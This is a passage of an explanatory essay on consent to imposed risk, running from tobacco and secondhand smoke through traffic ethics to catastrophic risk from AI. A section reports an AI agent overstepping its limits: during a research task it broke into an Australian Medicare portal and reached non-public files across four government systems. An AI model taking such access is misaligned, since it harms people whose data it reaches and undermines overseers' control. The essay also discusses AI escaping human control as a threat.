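In an article for the Cato Institute, Levy objects that liability came to depend on whether a smoker was on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. A smoker who sued for his own cancer would probably lose, while the state could recover the cost of treating the same cancer. This inconsistency is real, but it arises because a smoker's choice can waive at most his own claim, not the taxpayers'. Levy's stronger objection is that Florida changed the rules for conduct that had already occurred.

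The states' theory was also never tested by a jury verdict and an appeal. Federal appeals courts rejected similar claims from union health funds, reasoning that the funds had lost money only because smokers had been injured. Dagan and White (2018), in *Governments, Citizens, and Injurious Industries*, would base governments' claims on the smokers' own rights, which is tidier but would again allow companies to argue that smokers knew the risks. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack soon after they signed the 1998 agreement, so smokers paid much of its cost.

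### Do early deaths save the public money?

The companies were reluctant to advertise another reply, that smokers die younger and so collect fewer years of pensions and nursing care. Barendregt, Bonneux and van der Maas calculated in *The Health Care Costs of Smoking* (1997) that smokers cost up to 40 percent more to treat than non-smokers of the same age. But if nobody smoked, total health costs would eventually be 7 percent higher for men and 4 percent higher for women, because more people would live to be old and ill. Viscusi also found that American smokers save other people more money than they cost them.

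Philip Morris commissioned a report that put the Czech government's net gain from smoking in 1999 at about $147 million. Most of this came from tobacco taxes, but some came from savings due to early deaths. The company apologized after the report became public in 2001.

The argument is sound as accounting. A state that claims to have lost money because of smoking should count its savings as well as its spending, and on that basis some states may have lost nothing. This weakens both the case for reimbursement and the common complaint that smokers burden everyone else.

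But the calculation covers only public budgets, and much of the saving is pension money that smokers lose by dying early. The argument is also no defense against a claim that the companies lied, or against a claim by a flight attendant who blames secondhand smoke for their lung cancer.

### Other people's drinking and gambling

The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that alcohol-related road crashes killed 298,000 people in 2019, and that someone else's drinking caused 156,000 of those deaths. Goodwin, Browne and colleagues surveyed 3,076 Australians for *A Typical Problem Gambler Affects Six Others* (2017) and found that one problem gambler typically harms six other people, most often a spouse or children. That figure depends on what people count as being affected, which can range from worry to losing a home.

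When drinkers or gamblers harm other people, brewers and bookmakers blame the customer, whom they had told to be responsible, rather than claim that the victims consented. This defense is reasonable for a brewery, which cannot see who is about to drive, but weaker for a bartender who pours a ninth drink for a man holding car keys. Many American states have dram shop laws, which make the bar liable to the people such a customer injures. Some of these states don't let an adult customer sue the bar over his own injuries, because he chose to drink.

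A gambler's family falls between users and bystanders. A husband whose wife bets their savings may have known about her habit for years and shared in her occasional wins. But knowing about the habit doesn't mean he agreed to the risk, and he may not find out about the losses until the money is gone.

### Why nobody can ask everyone

It must sometimes be acceptable for a company or a person to expose others to danger without their consent, because otherwise no one could be allowed to drive. In 2023, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, about 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads, while Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles, or one death for every 445 million miles. A ten-mile trip therefore has about a 1 in 44 million chance of killing a pedestrian. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years, the chance is about 1 in 740.

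If every pedestrian had a right to refuse the risk of being hit by a car, a driver would need permission from everyone along the route, and one refusal would be enough to prevent the trip. The same is true of flying a plane or burning leaves. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example in *Imposing Risks* (1985) is lighting a gas stove to make coffee, which nobody thinks requires the neighbors' permission, even though it puts them at a tiny risk of an explosion.

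One solution is to ignore risks below a certain size. Holm examines this strategy and one other in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). But Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), had already found no natural point at which the chance of violating someone's rights becomes too small to count as a violation. The tiny risks of driving add up to 7,300 deaths. The reason for imposing a risk also matters. Suppose a man points a gun at strangers for fun, and the gun has a 1 in 44 million chance of going off. He endangers each of them no more than a driver does on a short trip, but he has no good reason for it.

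In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that a theory of risk has to consider the rights of both the people who impose risks and those exposed to them. A complete ban on imposing risks would keep pedestrians very safe but also prevent them from doing anything.

### Fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers may endanger a pedestrian, for example, because she is also allowed to endanger them by driving, and they are all better off with cars than without.

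Hansson's appeal to an exchange of risks works well for two careful drivers in similar cars. It works less well when one drives a three-ton pickup and the other a small hatchback, since the pickup's driver imposes much more danger than he faces. A blind man who will never drive exposes nobody to the danger of his driving in return. Hansson can answer that the blind man also gains from ambulances, buses and deliveries, but this answer relies on the benefits of traffic rather than on an exchange of risks.

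Secondhand smoke fails the test more clearly. Two smokers in a closed room endanger each other about equally, but a waiter poses no comparable risk to the smoker he serves. The waiter would also lose nothing by doing the same job in clean air.

In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick gives a more exact way of asking whether a risk works to each person's advantage. He develops the view, shared with Scanlon, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The difficulty is deciding whether to weigh objections before or after the harm happens. If we weigh them afterward, the family of a dead pedestrian has a much stronger complaint than a commuter who would have had to take the train, and driving looks indefensible. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally weighed objections afterward, by comparing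 how people actually end up.

Frick thinks people's objections to a risk should be based on their prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralyzed limb. The second would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if doctors used the second, but it gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks doctors may use it.

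A pedestrian's risk of being killed by a car is about 1 in 46,000 a year on average, and most people gain enough from road transport to make that risk worthwhile. But an average can hide people for whom it is not, such as a woman who lives beside a highway she never uses. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that theories like Frick's avoid this problem, arguing that when philosophers apply them to ordinary risky activities, they either still add up costs and benefits across people or forbid almost everything.

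Frick's test still distinguishes driving from smoking in a bar. Unlike consent, it also gives companies a reason to add cheap safety devices, because these improve the prospects of people who never bought the product.

### Paying for the damage

If some people can expect to lose more than they gain from a risk, perhaps whoever imposes it can compensate them. Nozick asked why people should not be free to cross others' boundaries as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that this would spread fear. If people could break arms for a fee, everyone would worry about their arms, including those who were never attacked and so never paid. Another was that a fixed payment afterward gives the attacker all the benefit of a deal that the victim might have bargained over.

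Fear is a weaker objection to driving, since most people walk beside traffic calmly. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, which arranges compensation in advance. But the required coverage is often only about $25,000 for one injured person, and no payment can compensate someone who has been killed.

To be compensated, victims must also show what hurt them. Most non-smokers with lung cancer would have trouble doing this, like the moderate drinker with breast cancer. If secondhand smoke raises the risk by 25 percent, it causes only one in five cases among people exposed to it. Courts require that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. Based on Hirayama's original figures, only the wives of the heaviest smokers would have met that test, with a 52 percent probability that secondhand smoke caused their cancer.

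On Frick's approach, if the pedestrian's prospects beforehand justified the driving, it is not obvious why the driver owes her anything when she is hit. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this kind of theory cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation. A defender could make insurance part of the rule, since most people would prefer a world in which injured pedestrians are paid. That seems right but incomplete, because most victims would base their claim on what the driver owes them rather than on a rule they would have preferred beforehand.

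### Who decides?

Pedestrians do not consent to the risk from each car, but they can vote for the people who set speed limits, license drivers and ban drunk driving. A legislature can hear from both commuters and pedestrians, weigh the commuters' time against the pedestrians' safety, and change the law when deaths mount. This is the best of the three replies to the paralysis problem because it gives people at risk a say without giving each of them a veto.

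Democratic approval of a risk is a limited defense when the risk falls on non-users. A majority of drivers can vote for roads that are lethal to people who walk. Children can't vote, and neither can people in other countries. Excluding people in other countries matters little for a speed limit, but it matters a great deal for a danger that crosses borders, as catastrophic risk from AI would. A law can also permit a risk without excusing the people who impose it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be careless, and a cigarette company that sells a legal product can still be responsible for what it hides.

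Voters and legislators also need honest information, much as consumers do. In 1987 the city council of Beverly Hills, California, voted to make restaurants smoke-free. The Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, which a public relations firm had created for the tobacco industry, fought the measure and then claimed that business had fallen by 30 percent. The council did not know who was behind the association, and it weakened the law. Sales tax records later showed that the ban had not affected revenue.

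## Could anyone consent to catastrophic risk from AI?

The worst outcomes that researchers fear from AI, mass death or a lasting loss of human control, could affect everyone on Earth, whereas a speed limit mostly affects people who can vote on it. No company has had to answer in court for an AI disaster of that size, and the courts might not survive one. But defenders of rapid AI development can already argue, much as in the informed-choice defense, that the public has welcomed AI, that sensible people would accept the gamble, and that elected governments allow it.

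### How large is the risk?

Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

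Well-known individuals disagree even more. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

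In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a more precise event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The table gives the median expert's answers and the expected deaths, which are the chance of the event multiplied by 800 million, a tenth of today's population. The expected deaths are minimums, since the event could kill many more.

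| By | Chance if AI progress is slow | Expected deaths | Chance if AI progress is rapid | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 640,000 | 1% | 8 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 8 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 16 million | 10% | 80 million |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office described the most advanced models as improving "much faster than anyone expected", which makes the rapid scenario harder to dismiss.

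Some estimates look higher because they include smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. It reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

### What expected deaths leave out

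A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. For each person, it is a 1 percent chance of dying. The average American's risk of being hit and killed by a car while on foot would take about 460 years to add up to 1 percent.

The same arithmetic can favor taking the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, accepting an extra 1 percent chance of extinction to get it 470 days sooner would prevent about as many expected deaths as it caused. If AI came even sooner, taking the risk would save lives on average.

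But an action isn't permissible just because its benefits outweigh its harms. A surgeon who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five patients would save four more lives than he took, yet almost everyone would call it murder. Nor is an action necessarily wrong when it does more harm than good, since people may drive for pleasure even though driving kills pedestrians.

In one respect, an AI developer has a stronger case than the surgeon, because everyone at risk from AI might also benefit from it, whereas the man the surgeon kills gets nothing from the operation. Whether the developer may go ahead therefore depends partly on what each person stands to gain and partly on whether anyone has agreed to the risk.

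### Who has accepted the risk?

A woman who pays for ChatGPT and has read widely about AI might be content to run a 1 percent chance of dying from it. At most, she would have accepted harm to herself. Her neighbor, who has never used a chatbot, would run the same risk without having accepted it. Even if a billion users felt as she does, about seven billion other people would not have given their consent.

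None of them can realistically refuse the risk. A waiter who dislikes smoke can look for another job, even if it pays less, but nobody can move out of reach of a global catastrophe. Even the woman cannot opt out, because canceling her subscription would barely change her risk.

More than two billion of the people at risk are children, and others are not born yet. A girl born in 2040 could die in a catastrophe in 2045 because of decisions that companies made before she was born. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would also wrong the people who would otherwise have been born later, since they would never exist, but those people could not consent either.

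Limited knowledge of the risk also makes consent difficult. Scientists could eventually tell smokers fairly accurately how many of them would die, but AI researchers can't give the public a comparable figure. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). The public also rates the risk lower than experts do. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, the median answer was 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the general public. Viscusi's smokers, by contrast, gave higher estimates of the risk of smoking than scientists did.

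A person can still accept a danger of unknown size, as when they eat a mushroom that might be poisonous, but this doesn't entitle them to impose the danger on everyone else.

AI companies compare most favorably with cigarette makers on candor about risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both. The tobacco companies' Frank Statement of 1954 contained no comparable warning. But a warning helps people protect themselves only if they can act on it. Nor does warning people obtain their consent, as when a factory announces to a town downstream that it may poison the river.

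Compensation can't replace consent here. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive the money. Even if AI killed only a tenth of humanity, paying $1 million for each death would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

AI has already affected people who were not using it, though on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a health research task, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

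According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on news reports and OpenAI's own account, the agent got into the portal on June 18 and reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier activity. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. The company later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

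Information Age reported in November that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. A minor breach is poor evidence that AI will kill millions of people, but it does show why user consent doesn't justify this kind of harm. Australians had not assigned the agent its task, and no terms of service could have made them responsible for what it did. Their government didn't know about the incident for almost three months, so it could not have warned them. The people in Scanlon's story about hazardous waste were warned to stay indoors.

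### Does using AI mean approving of it?

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about one American adult in four uses a chatbot daily. A defender of the companies could treat this as a sign of public confidence. But in the same survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it too slow, according to Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*.

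These answers are compatible. A student may use ChatGPT because it explains chemistry well and all her classmates have it, and still wish its makers would slow down. If she gives it up, her grades may suffer while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. Her use is good evidence that she values the product, which would matter if a government proposed to ban chatbots. But superintelligence is a different product that nobody has yet offered her, so her use of ChatGPT is poor evidence that she approves of building it.

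### Would people agree if they thought it through?

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree to something if asked under suitable conditions. Bostrom's argument is about prudence rather than consent, but it is the most promising basis for such a claim. He thinks building superintelligence is like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, not like playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it he will die fairly soon anyway.

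In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. Let *x* be the chance that it goes wrong. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

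In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve while people wait. Some also give less weight to each extra year as lives get longer, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead* that in some versions an immediate launch is still the best choice at a 95 percent risk of doom. He also objects to Bostrom's exclusive focus on people now alive. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that the paper leaves out other factors that affect the best timing overall.

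The calculation doesn't address whether a surgeon has the patient's actual permission, which he normally needs. Doctors may rely on what a patient would have wanted if he is unconscious and treatment can't wait, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, and he may refuse an operation that would probably help him. Most adults alive today could answer questions about AI, so the surgical comparison suggests that they should be asked too.

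People would also have reason to answer differently. Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. Suppose again that success adds 20 years to everyone's life. A man with 5 years left would gain on average at any risk below 80 percent, because he would be trading 5 years for a chance at 25. A child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 percent. At a 50 percent risk, the man should therefore favor a launch that the child should oppose, even though the same decision would bind them both.

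People also care about more than how long they can expect to live. A lottery that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would raise everyone's life expectancy slightly, from 40 years to 42. Almost anyone would refuse it, if only because most of the people they love would die. Some would also refuse because they want humanity to continue after their own deaths, as parents often do. A life expectancy calculation leaves out these values, so it isn't enough to predict what people would accept.

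### Can voters authorize it?

Voters can't consent for everyone, but they can authorize some risks, as they do with traffic. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while only 8 percent thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

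The poll makes it hard to argue that Americans have endorsed the current pace. They also have no obvious way to change that pace by voting, since 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. But the poll doesn't show that they would refuse every risk of catastrophe, because it didn't ask what chance they would accept in return for cures or higher incomes.

Some campaigners want the public to approve superintelligence before companies develop it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that companies can do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The signers include five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from both left and right, according to the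 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the organizers' own polling, in which 64 percent favored the statement and 5 percent favored the status quo.

The signers are self-selected, and a campaign's own poll deserves some caution, although the Associated Press poll supports the same conclusion. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, or in which countries. It still comes closer to asking for consent than any available alternative, because it counts silence as refusal.

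On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails that he wants countries to adopt:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
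- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

OpenAI's 84-day delay is the kind of conduct that the second guardrail should prevent. Together the four guardrails would give the public better information and more protection, but they would not give the public a way to refuse. Britain's voters also can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people in Kenya or Peru. Burnham plans to seek the agreement through the G20, a group of major economies, which would cover far more people. But many countries are not members in their own right, and some members don't hold free elections.

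### The developers' case for going ahead

Developers can reply that societies accept other useful technologies, such as cars, power stations and air travel, without unanimous consent, and that nothing would get done if each person could veto every risk. The benefits of AI could reach almost everyone, including people who never pay for it. A veto would also impose a risk. If one cautious person could block a system that would cure cancer, she would be deciding for the patients who die waiting, without their consent.

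The paralysis problem is a strong argument against requiring everyone's permission. But it doesn't show that a company may decide alone, and each reply to the problem limits what the argument can justify.

The first reply was to ignore very small risks. A company could use this reply only by showing that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is not tiny. No company can show this at present, because estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

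Hansson would allow the risk as part of a fair system that works to each person's advantage, so the gains would have to reach the people who bear the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected large gains in health and wealth, but some doubted that the wealth would be widely shared. A farmer in Malawi who shares the risk but can't afford the new medicines has a strong complaint that a vague promise of abundance does not resolve.

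Frick's test, which looks at each person's prospects beforehand, would also require developers to remove any danger they could without much loss to the people at risk. Delay causes deaths only if the delayed system would have prevented them, and a narrower system built for drug research might prevent many of them with less danger, which weakens the argument against delay. Even when Bostrom counts every death from waiting, his calculations often support a pause before full deployment. A company that skipped the pause to beat a competitor could not cite those calculations in its defense.

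Competition is a separate excuse for imposing the risk. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. He may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But every company can make the same argument, which supports a common limit on all of them rather than public acceptance of the risk.

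Developers could insure against breaches like the one in Australia and pay for the damage. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so developers have to rely entirely on precautions to make that risk acceptable, whereas drivers can also rely on compensation.

If developers rely on democratic approval instead, voters need to learn what the companies know in time to act on it, and governments need the power to refuse. Voters and governments also need to be able to reverse their decisions. A legislature that sets a speed limit too high can lower it after the first deaths, but it may be unable to undo its approval of an AI system that has escaped human control. Voters in more than one country would have to approve such a system before its launch.
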